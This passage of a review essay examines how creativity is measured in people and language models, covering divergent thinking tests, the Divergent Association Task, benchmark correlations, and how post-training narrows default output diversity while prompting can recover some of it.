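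Producing more ideas may help people find a good one. If every idea has a 10% chance of being good, someone with four ideas has a 34% chance of at least one good idea, and someone with twelve has a 72% chance. Psychologists call this assumption of equal chances the equal-odds rule. It may understate the advantage of persistence, because people's later ideas tend to be more creative than their first few.

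In a study of 50 college students, Milgram and Arad (1981), *Ideational fluency as a predictor of original problem solving*, found some support for this view. Scores on Wallach and Kogan's tests, which use a lenient standard for what counts as a solution, correlated highly with scores for original solutions to problems with a strict standard.

But listing many things isn't obviously the same as inventing them. Silvia (2013) notes that a leading model of intelligence classifies idea generation under broad retrieval ability, the ability to bring things to mind from memory. Someone can recall thirty household objects in a minute without having an original thought. If a divergent thinking test yields little more than a count of valid answers, it may be hard to distinguish from a test of retrieval.

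The best way to find out whether originality and ideational fluency are separate abilities is to measure them with separate tasks. *Is Flexibility More than Fluency and Originality?* (Weiss and Wilhelm, 2022) did this with 409 adults in Germany. For ideational fluency, people gave as many answers as they could to four kinds of task, such as naming things that humans can't eat. For originality, they gave a single answer, as original as they could make it, to tasks such as nicknaming a bathtub or combining two objects into a doorstop. Raters scored the originality answers.

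Quantity and originality had a correlation of 0.75 after correction for measurement error, even though a long list couldn't raise anyone's originality score in this study. The link is therefore not just a product of adding up points. A model with one combined ability also fitted the data about as well as a model with two. But the correlation means that the two abilities share a little over half their variation, and with only two originality tasks, the study may not have been able to detect the difference between them. Weiss and Wilhelm combined the two partly to keep their later analysis simple.

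That analysis was about flexibility, the variety of a person's ideas. When researchers score ideational fluency and flexibility from the same list, the two scores are bound to be related, because the number of ideas equals the number of categories multiplied by the average number of ideas per category. Weiss and Wilhelm mention correlations of 0.86 and 0.98 from earlier studies of this kind. They instead measured flexibility with a separate task, in which people wrote four-word sentences whose words began with given letters, such as T, G, F and U. Raters counted how many sentences differed in kind from the earlier ones.

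The combined ability accounted for 61% of the variation in flexibility. The remaining 39% was not significantly related to working memory, mental speed or self-reported creative activity, so these measures gave no clear evidence that it reflected a distinct talent for variety. The combined ability correlated with self-reported creative activity at 0.44. Weiss and Wilhelm conclude that flexibility, as they measured it, adds nothing useful.

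This conclusion may not apply to other kinds of variety. All six flexibility items used the same unusual task, making varied sentences from four initials, and a person who is good at that might not be good at thinking of varied uses for a brick. Some of the unexplained 39% could be skill at this word game, which is unlikely to predict how often people paint or write songs. The paper calls for studies with a broader range of flexibility tasks.

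### Telling people to be creative

Some tests ask for as many ideas as possible, and others ask for creative ones. In *A New Perspective on the Multidimensionality of Divergent Thinking Tasks*, Forthmann, Bürkner and colleagues (2019) compared the two instructions using data from 249 people. Each person listed uses for eight objects, four under each instruction, and two raters scored each list as a whole from 1 to 5.

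Lists were rated higher when people were told to be creative. When people were told to list many ideas, too few lists received the top rating for the researchers to analyse that step of the scale. When people were told to be creative, too few received the lowest rating. Unless the objects in one condition were much easier, many of the people who wrote dull lists could have written better ones.

The instruction also seemed to change what the ratings measured. The researchers treated each step up the rating scale separately and tested whether the same people tended to reach all of them. When people were trying to be creative, the abilities needed for the different steps correlated between 0.73 and 0.89, and a single ability explained the ratings about as well as several. When people were trying to list many ideas, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.77, and several abilities fitted better.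 In this second case, some people were probably listing whatever they could remember, while others waited until they thought of something clever.

Forthmann and colleagues also compared the creative quality of each person's shorter and longer lists. The two correlated at about 0.7 under both instructions, so they share roughly half their variation. Being good at producing a few creative ideas is related to being good at producing many, but these do not appear to be quite the same ability.

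Asking people to be creative increases the differences between them and makes their scores more valid, according to research from 1975 that Silvia and colleagues cite. The instruction therefore affects how people compare with each other. Under a vague instruction, then, part of the difference between two people's scores comes from what each thought the researcher wanted. A clear instruction reduces this problem, but it can't make everyone try equally hard, so a capable person who is bored by the task may still score low.

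The instruction also changes what ideational fluency measures. If a researcher asks for as many uses as possible, a student who writes three probably had trouble thinking of more. If the researcher asks for creative uses, the student may have thought of a dozen and rejected nine. Weiss and Wilhelm complain that many studies simply ask people to be creative, then score the same answers for quantity, originality and flexibility. They recommend telling people which of these the test will score.

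## Whether test scores predict creative work in people and in models

Better scoring doesn't guarantee that divergent thinking tests have criterion validity, meaning that their scores predict creative work. Psychologists have studied this link since the 1960s, and the evidence suggests it is real but weak.

### Divergent thinking and creative achievement

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews the human evidence before testing language models. It cites two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Kyung Hee Kim's, from 2008, found a correlation of about 0.22 between divergent thinking scores and creative achievement. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an update, found about 0.17.

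A correlation of 0.17 is little help in identifying individual high achievers. If scores and achievement both follow a bell curve, someone in the top tenth of scorers has about a 16% chance of being in the top tenth of achievers, compared with 10% for a person chosen at random.

The true link may be stronger, because creative achievement is hard to measure. Many studies use the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, in which people report their own accomplishments in ten fields, such as music, cooking and inventions. In each field, eight statements range from having no training to winning awards. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, note that scores are usually very lopsided because most people have achieved little or nothing in most fields. This lopsidedness tends to lower correlations. In an extreme case,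 if a researcher recorded only whether each person was among the top 5% of achievers, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.19.

Random error lowers correlations too. Yörük and Sen (2022), in *A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire*, put the questionnaire's average reliability at 0.765, where 1 means no error. Correcting for the questionnaire's error raises the correlation from 0.17 to 0.19. If the divergent thinking test had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for error in both measures would raise it to 0.23.

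On the other hand, self-reports may inflate the link. People who think of themselves as creative may try harder on the test and also describe their accomplishments more generously. In 58 of the 70 studies behind the 0.17, people took the test and reported their past achievements at about the same time. Those studies didn't test whether scores predict later work, and the practice of making things might have improved the scores.

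The best-known exception is Torrance's long study of schoolchildren. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) calls it perhaps the most compelling evidence for divergent thinking tests. Children who did well on the Torrance tests reported significantly more creative accomplishments as adults, and the scores still predicted accomplishment in a follow-up after 50 years.

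The study had lost most of its participants by the 50-year follow-up. It had 211 people at 22 years, 99 at 40 years, and 60 at 50 years. With 60 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.51. The people who still answered after 50 years may also have had more to report than those who dropped out.

### Do intelligence tests predict it as well?

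Intelligence tests predict creative achievement about as well as divergent thinking tests do. Karwowski and his co-authors combined 117 correlations between intelligence and creative achievement from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16. The correlation was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts.

Divergent thinking scores might therefore predict achievement only because intelligent people both score higher on the tests and achieve more. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, found a weak average correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking scores across 112 studies with 34,610 people.

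That overlap is too small to fully explain the link. If all three averages held in one group of people, removing the part of achievement that intelligence predicts would lower divergent thinking's correlation with achievement from 0.17 to about 0.13. This is a rough estimate because the averages come from different studies and tests, but it suggests that divergent thinking tests predict some achievement that intelligence doesn't.

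It is less clear what divergent thinking tests add to intelligence tests. For *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) published nine models of how scores on two Torrance tests and an intelligence test might be related, then gave people the tests. None of the models fitted the data well, so the study couldn't determine whether the two kinds of test measure one attribute or two.

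### One creative ability or many

The correlations might be low because, as Baer argues, creativity is specific to each field and there is no general ability for a test to measure. In 2011, he reported that scores on the Alternative Uses Task had almost no correlation with creative achievement.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the ability behind creative achievement is general. Karwowski and colleagues point out that very few people accomplish much in more than one field. But specialised achievement would be common even if the ability were general, because a woman who spends twenty years learning to compose can't spend those years on chemistry.

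Short tasks avoid this problem, since anybody can write a poem and make a collage in one afternoon. Even then, a general ability might produce only a small correlation between the two. Suppose it correlates 0.4 with the quality of both people's poems and their collages, and nothing else connects them. The quality of the poems and collages will then correlate only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and a researcher would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A general ability that correlated 0.8 with each would produce a correlation of 0.64, which would be easy to detect. Low correlations between kinds of work are therefore good evidence against a dominant general ability, but weak evidence against a modest one.

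Beaty and Johnson defend the general view partly by citing Torrance's follow-ups, while acknowledging that others disagree. The follow-ups are consistent with a general ability that helps in many fields, but also with a general willingness to work hard at whatever a teacher, or later an employer, assigns.

### Ten unrelated nouns

The Alternative Uses Task is quick to give but slow to score, because people have to read every answer. A computer can score the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021. People list ten unrelated nouns, leaving out proper nouns and technical terms. The scoring program takes the first seven valid words, averages the cosine distance between the embeddings of all 21 pairs, and multiplies by 100.

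The standard embeddings, called GloVe, give each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words it often appears near in a large collection of text. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* puts the usual range of scores at 60 to 110. One weak word can lower a score considerably. If six words average 80 apart and the seventh is only 50 from each of them, perhaps because it is a near-synonym of one and related to the rest, the score is (15 × 80 + 6 × 50) / 21, or about 71.

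The test is based on Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 theory that creative thinking connects ideas most people would keep apart. Beaty and Johnson give the example of "hammer", which is close to "nail" and far from "tissue". But the most distant connection isn't necessarily the most creative. They describe a study in which researchers asked people to respond to words with common, creative or random answers. The creative answers were further from the original word than the common ones, but closer than the random ones.

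Olson's team validated the test mainly against the Alternative Uses Task. According to Schapiro and colleagues, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.51. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these correlations are only moderately strong evidence of convergent validity, because both tests are short and verbal, and a large vocabulary probably helps with each.

Scores on the noun task correlate more weakly with what people believe about their own creativity. *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale* reports a correlation of 0.18 between its questionnaire and the noun task, and cites an earlier correlation of 0.23 between the task and people's confidence in their creative ability.

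### Why correlations do not chain

Since the noun task correlates with the Alternative Uses Task, and the Alternative Uses Task correlates with creative achievement, it is tempting to conclude that people who name unrelated nouns tend to achieve more. This doesn't follow. If one test has a correlation of *a* with a second, and the second has a correlation of *b* with an outcome, the first test's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere in the range

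*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For links of 0.4 and 0.2, the range is 0.08 ± 0.90, or from about −0.82 to 0.98.

Geometry explains why the range is so wide. You can draw each measure as an arrow so that the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.4 is an angle of about 66°, and 0.2 is about 78°. The first and third arrows can therefore be anywhere from 12° apart (a correlation of 0.98), if they lie on the same side of the second, to 145° apart (a correlation of −0.82), if they lie on opposite sides.

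The extremes are unlikely in practice. If the noun task were related to achievement only through whatever the Alternative Uses Task measures, the correlation would be the product, 0.08. It could also easily be zero, for example if the two tests agree because both reward vocabulary, while the Alternative Uses Task predicts achievement because it also rewards persistence. Even a positive correlation is guaranteed only if *a*² + *b*² is more than 1, so if the first correlation is 0.4, the second must be above 0.92. Finding out whether the noun task predicts creative work therefore requires comparing it with creative work directly.

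### High scores without creativity

Direct comparison is even more important for language models, because a program can do well on the noun task without any creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple "greedy" algorithm that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. It averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people.

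The human figure isn't quite comparable with the other two, because the algorithm's and models' scores are averages over three kinds of embedding, while Olson's team published people's scores only for GloVe. With GloVe alone, the models average about 84.5, which is roughly six points higher than people instead of three.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* compared 15 models from 2022 to 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an even simpler baseline, a program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary database. It used Sentence-BERT embeddings because GloVe tends to exaggerate the distance between rare words. None of the models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

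They also found that most models scored higher when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise their score. They interpret this as a sign of familiarity with the test, although a clearer goal might also have helped a model unfamiliar with it.

These results don't show that the test is useless for models. Its usefulness depends on whether high scores go with creative work among the people or models taking it. A calculator can pass an arithmetic exam without understanding numbers, but a teacher may still be able to use the exam to find out which pupils understand them. Schapiro and colleagues draw a comparison with the digit span test, in which people repeat a string of digits from memory. It is useful in human intelligence testing because working memory limits people's thinking, but it would reveal little about a machine that can hold any number of digits.

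They suggest that a model might get a high score because it memorised a list of distant words, learned something like the greedy algorithm, or has a general capacity for making distant associations. Only the general capacity should help it write a story. They cite one experiment that supports this third explanation, in which strengthening the parts of a model that matter for divergent thinking raised both its noun scores and people's ratings of how creative its longer work was.

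### Fifty-five models and seven benchmarks

In their main study, Schapiro and colleagues gave creativity tests to 55 post-trained models from ten developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model did the noun task 40 times at each of three temperatures. The models also took the Remote Associates Test, in which they had to find a word that connects three others. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". A third test, PACE, scores chains of twenty words, each a free association with the one before.

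The researchers then compared the scores with published results on seven benchmarks, three of which are about creative writing. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two responses. EQ-Bench uses a Claude Sonnet model to compare answers to 32 prompts. In Mazur, a group of models grades short stories that must include certain characters, objects and themes.

The embedding distances from *Artificial Hivemind* and the utility score from NoveltyBench also measure diversity across samples. In Kombine, models invent concepts by combining unrelated things, and in LiveIdeaBench they propose research ideas from a single keyword.

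A better model will tend to do better on almost any test, so a correlation with creative writing might only reflect general capability. The researchers therefore report two numbers. What they call validity is the ordinary correlation between test and benchmark. Specificity is the correlation that remains after they remove the part of the benchmark that general capability predicts. They measure general capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. If *v* is the validity, *a* is the test's correlation with MMLU-Pro and *R* is the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro, then

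specificity = (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *R*²)

Suppose a writing benchmark correlates at 0.8 with MMLU-Pro, and two tests each have a validity of 0.5. If the first test correlates at 0.6 with MMLU-Pro, its specificity is (0.5 − 0.48) / 0.6, or 0.03, so it adds almost nothing. If the second test correlates at only 0.2 with MMLU-Pro, its specificity is 0.57.

The table shows the results for the noun task and the Remote Associates Test. The specificity figures are usually based on fewer models than the number shown, because some models had no MMLU-Pro score.

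| Benchmark | Models | Noun task, validity | Noun task, specificity | Remote Associates, validity | Remote Associates, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (writing) | 54 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench (writing) | 35 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Mazur (writing) | 21 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Hivemind (variety) | 25 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench (variety and quality) | 27 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
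| Kombine (combining concepts) | 20 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench (research ideas) | 28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The noun task was the only test with statistically significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks. PACE had validities between 0.71 and 0.76 on writing, but its specificity was significant on only two of the three benchmarks. The Remote Associates Test predicted writing about as well as you would expect from a test of general capability, and almost none of its predictive power remained once the researchers controlled for MMLU-Pro. No test had significant specificity for more than one kind of creative work, which Baer would probably have expected.

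### How good is the evidence on writing?

These benchmarks mostly reward writing well, which is not necessarily the same as writing creatively. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the response they prefer, and much of Mazur's grading concerns whether the story includes the required elements. EQ-Bench and Mazur also use language models as judges, whose judgments of creativity often differ from people's. The noun task's validity was lowest on Chatbot Arena, the only writing benchmark that people judged.

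The result also depends on the embeddings. The figures in the table combine GloVe, Sentence-BERT and FastText embeddings. With GloVe alone, which researchers normally use to score the task, specificity was 0.29 on Chatbot Arena, 0.31 on EQ-Bench and 0.55 on Mazur, and only the Mazur result was significant.

Controlling for MMLU-Pro scores probably doesn't remove all of general capability either, because the best models now have similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4 got 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87%, but their EQ-Bench ratings were 1,516 and 1,991. The newer model also scored higher on the noun task, 89.6 against 86.7. It may be a better model in ways that no longer show up in MMLU-Pro scores, in which case some of the noun task's specificity is general capability.

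The opposite error is possible too. If general capability is part of what makes a model creative, controlling for it removes some of the creativity. Schapiro and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much validity and specificity a test can have at once:

specificity ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²)

Chatbot Arena's writing ratings correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores. Even a test that predicted those ratings perfectly would have a specificity of only 0.49, so low specificity on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the test is poor.

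Finally, the significance tests treat the models as independent, but 16 of the 55 come from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so the effective sample is smaller than 55. The three positive results on writing support each other somewhat, though many of the same models appear in all three.

### One good list, forty times

None of the tests significantly predicted either benchmark for variety. This includes the noun task, which measures how different the words are within a single list, so a model can score well by writing the same list every time.

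Several models come close to doing this. GPT-5.4 had the highest noun score of the 55 models, and at a temperature of 1 it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in fifth place, used "justice" in all 40. Raising GPT-5.4's temperature to 2 made little difference, and "quasar" then appeared in every list. Across 40 lists of ten words, GPT-5.4 used about 100 different words. Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, used more than 350 and still came 14th, so a model can do fairly well without repeating itself.

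Schapiro and colleagues distinguish "point creativity", the ability to produce one response that connects distant ideas, from "distributional creativity", the ability to keep producing different responses. They call a model "jagged" if it has much more of one than the other. They gave the noun task to five base models and their post-trained versions, collecting 40 lists from each, to see how post-training affects the two kinds of creativity.

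| Model | Score, base | Score, post-trained | Different words, base | Different words, post-trained | Most repeated word, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
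| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | |

The fall in variety is more convincing than the rise in scores, because it happened in all five models. The average score rose by four points, but Gemma accounts for nearly two-thirds of that, and Qwen's score fell. Without Gemma, the average gain is under two points. Llama 3.2 3B is the most extreme case: after post-training, it wrote almost the same ten words every time and still outscored the average person.

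This is better evidence than the benchmark correlations that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. The correlations come from so few models that a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. The correlation of 0.30 with Hivemind, from 25 models, is compatible with a true value from about −0.11 to 0.62. The correlation of 0.06 with NoveltyBench, from 27 models, is compatible with −0.33 to 0.43.

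The measurements of variety are also rough. Jiang and colleagues published only the share of answer pairs in each similarity band, so Schapiro and colleagues had to estimate each model's average from those bands. The estimate could be off by as much as 0.05, and the models' diversity scores range only from 0.11 to 0.23. Neither benchmark had results for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models that repeated "quasar" and "justice", so the comparison doesn't include them. NoveltyBench's utility score also counts quality, so it doesn't measure variety alone.

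Repetition may not be a failure at this task. The prompt asks for words that are as different as possible, and if a model has found a list that is hard to improve on, there is little to gain from a different one. Schapiro and colleagues expect the two abilities to go together in people, which would make people less uneven than models, but this is hard to check because people can't take the same test without remembering their earlier lists.

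### Adding a cue word

Random nouns score well on the Divergent Association Task because the words don't have to fit anything. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* tries to fix this with a conditional version, in which a model lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all related to a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "whole".

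The researchers score the distances between the words as before, and separately measure relevance as the words' average similarity to the cue. A model qualifies only if its words are significantly more relevant than random nouns. Its score is then the average distance between its words, and additional relevance does not raise it.

This changed the ranking of the 15 models. Smaller models designed for speed, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, generally had the highest scores, while larger ones produced words that were closer to the cue and to each other. The paper hypothesizes that training may make large models "more appropriate but less creative".

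The scoring method could produce the same pattern without any difference in creativity. All 15 models easily passed the relevance test, so it didn't affect their order. Once a model has passed, its score rises as its answers get further from the cue, and a model that understands the cue less well may give distant answers by accident. If relevance continued to count beyond the minimum, the models would rank differently. The paper recommends reporting relevance and distance side by side for this reason.

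In a small comparison with people, eleven volunteers wrote 99 valid lists. The smaller models' distances were closer to the volunteers' than the larger models' were, and many of the larger models stayed closer to the cue than people did. But the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory, and most of the volunteers were native Dutch speakers working in English.

The larger group of models in Schapiro and colleagues' study also ranks differently on the conditional task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was fourth from the bottom on the original task and second from the top on the conditional one, while GPT-5.4 fell from first to the middle. Few people would choose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-5.4 for creative work, and GPT-5.4 also scores higher on benchmarks, with an EQ-Bench rating of 2,019 compared with 519 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

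In the main analysis, the conditional score did not significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. Its correlations were 0.00, 0.04 and 0.29 with the writing benchmarks, and 0.25 with each of the two benchmarks for variety. A correlation of 0.25 is too small to be significant with so few models, but a weak link is still possible.

Relevance to the cue did better by itself, correlating at 0.50 with Chatbot Arena, 0.42 with EQ-Bench and 0.58 with Kombine. After the researchers controlled for MMLU-Pro, only the correlation with Chatbot Arena was still significant, at 0.33. The conditional task therefore contains some information about how well a model writes, but the final score uses relevance only as a minimum requirement, which leaves most of that information out.

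## What post-training changes in default outputs and in creative capacity

The argument that post-training makes language models less creative has two premises:

1. Post-training lowers a model's diversity scores.
2. Diversity scores track creative capacity, so training that lowers the scores also lowers the capacity.

If both are true, post-training lowers creative capacity. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* made roughly this argument when it treated a chat model's similar sentences about Grace Hopper as evidence of constrained creativity.

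A correlation between diversity and creativity is not enough to support the second premise. A hot forehead is a good sign of fever, but a wet cloth can cool the forehead without treating the fever. Similarly, post-training might lower diversity scores without affecting whatever makes a model creative.

Most diversity scores measure only a model's default output, which is what it produces when somebody simply asks for a poem or a use for a brick. The model's creative capacity is the range of original and appropriate answers it can produce under some reasonable prompt.

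### How far the scores fall

Some early evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared two versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B trained to summarise Reddit posts. One learned only from example summaries, and the other also went through reinforcement learning on human preferences. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The preference-trained version's summaries of the same post varied much less, as measured by both expectation-adjusted distinct and embedding distance. The two versions did not differ meaningfully on a third score, which uses a classifier to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or entail one another.

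Neither version is a base model, so this comparison measures what preference training adds to training on examples, not the effect of post-training as a whole. Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspect that their scores work badly on long answers. Summarising is a poor test of creativity because the post determines most of the content.

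*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, with two post-trained versions. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6.

| Score | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all tasks | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
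| Vendi score, all tasks | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Embedding distance, stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score, stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

These falls are large and consistent with the drop at every stage of OLMo-2's training and the smaller range of nouns that five models used after post-training. Wording, however, became more varied, as it did in Guo and colleagues' study. Expectation-adjusted distinct for Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, perhaps because base models often get stuck repeating phrases at low temperatures.

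The size of the loss depends on the training. Think's developers trained it first on example answers from two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's embedding diversity. Instruct started from that model, and further training on answers from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. Preference training then removed another 23% of the base model's diversity. Other versions of Olmo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning without either of these steps, and they kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

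The versions that kept their variety didn't write better stories. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but it preferred Think's and Instruct's to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A model judge may reward polish more than creativity. Even so, the greater variety among the base model's 16 stories seems a poor reason to call it the better storyteller.

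Some of the lost diversity was mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured the fall in diversity among all outputs, then among correct outputs only. For following precise instructions, 83% of the fall remained among correct outputs. For mathematics the figure was 57–64%, and for two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%. The rest of the fall came from removing errors. Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can divide their loss of diversity in this way.

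### Counting only the outputs that are good enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a score that ignores bad outputs. They call it effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form,

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid outputs / total number of outputs

Suppose two models each suggest ten uses for a brick. Model A gives ten different answers, but only two are usable. Model B gives five different answers, each twice, and four of the five are usable.

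| | Total outputs | Different outputs | Different usable outputs | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

Model A produces twice as many different outputs as model B, but model B has twice the effective semantic diversity. Model B is also the better choice for someone who will read only ten answers.

As with other counts of distinct ideas, the ranking can reverse with more samples. After 100 outputs, model A might have produced 20 usable ideas and model B still only four. Effective semantic diversity therefore measures what a user gets from a fixed number of outputs, and a model's capacity may be larger.

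Shypula and colleagues first applied the idea to computer programs, because a computer can check them without a human or model judge. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks, each describing an input and asking for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they give identical results on every test input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

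For stories, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, along with post-trained versions such as Tülu 3, and included prompts with worked examples. This table gives the effect of preference training in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the preference-trained models scored higher.

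| Compared with | Task | Diversity without regard to quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Programs | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Base models | Stories | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Models trained on examples only | Programs | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| Models trained on examples only | Stories | −2.39 | +1.54 |

The ranking reverses in every row, and the preference-trained models score higher because more of their outputs are good. But when only valid programs are counted, they produced 1.31 standard deviations more duplicates than the models trained only on examples.

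How much quality should count is debatable. The formula for stories gives two mediocre stories with little in common (quality 0.5, similarity 0.2) a distance of 0.20 and two good but similar stories (quality 0.9, similarity 0.7) a distance of 0.24, though some readers would prefer the first pair.

Broken programs can also raise a model's score if the researchers used the formula for programs as printed. The score is an average over pairs of programs, and the printed formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program five times and five broken ones would score 0.56, while a model that wrote the working program ten times would score 0. The formula for stories avoids this, because a quality of zero makes the distance zero.

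### When someone asks for more variety

*SimpleStrat*, which presents a method for getting more varied answers, opens with the example of a model that chose rock 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock, paper, scissors. The entropy of its choices was about 0.08 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58. This doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to choose paper or scissors.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that post-training produces such narrow defaults partly because people like familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more probable. If training rewards this preference, then among equally good answers the ideal result of training is

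new probability ∝ (base probability)<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Here *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Raising probabilities to the power *γ* has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a base model answers "doorstop" 60% of the time, "paperweight" 30% and "planter" 10%. If *γ* is 3, these become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The model can still produce "planter", but only about once in 240 answers.

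The theory doesn't explain why summaries of the same post became less varied when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty. It implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more variety.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers at once (usually five) with a probability for each. They tested it on ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On poems, stories and jokes, it raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. People also rated how different the two outputs in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

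| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers at once | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities adds little. Its test measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that models covered when asked for up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked only for answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%.

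The paper on verbalized sampling reports a 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores". This appears to be the gain for poems in its table, which would make it a gain in diversity, not quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. Its scores fell when the prompt asked for five answers at once, whether or not it also asked for their probabilities, though they fell less for larger models. Two more elaborate versions, which had the model reason first or spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

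The clearest evidence about post-training comes from Tülu 3 70B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The base model's continuations of poems had a diversity of 45.4%. With a plain prompt, diversity fell to 20.8% after training on examples and 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. Changing the prompt therefore recovered most of the diversity that preference training appeared to remove.

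*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But the only inference-time remedy it tested was turning off Think's written reasoning, which had almost no effect on diversity. It did not test asking the model for variety.

Other methods vary the prompt between answers, as Moon and colleagues did with their invented people. They created these people by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a pool of short descriptions and keeping those whose embeddings were far from the rest. Diversity increased greatly, and an automated judge's scores rose by 26.1% for originality and 49.5% for flexibility.

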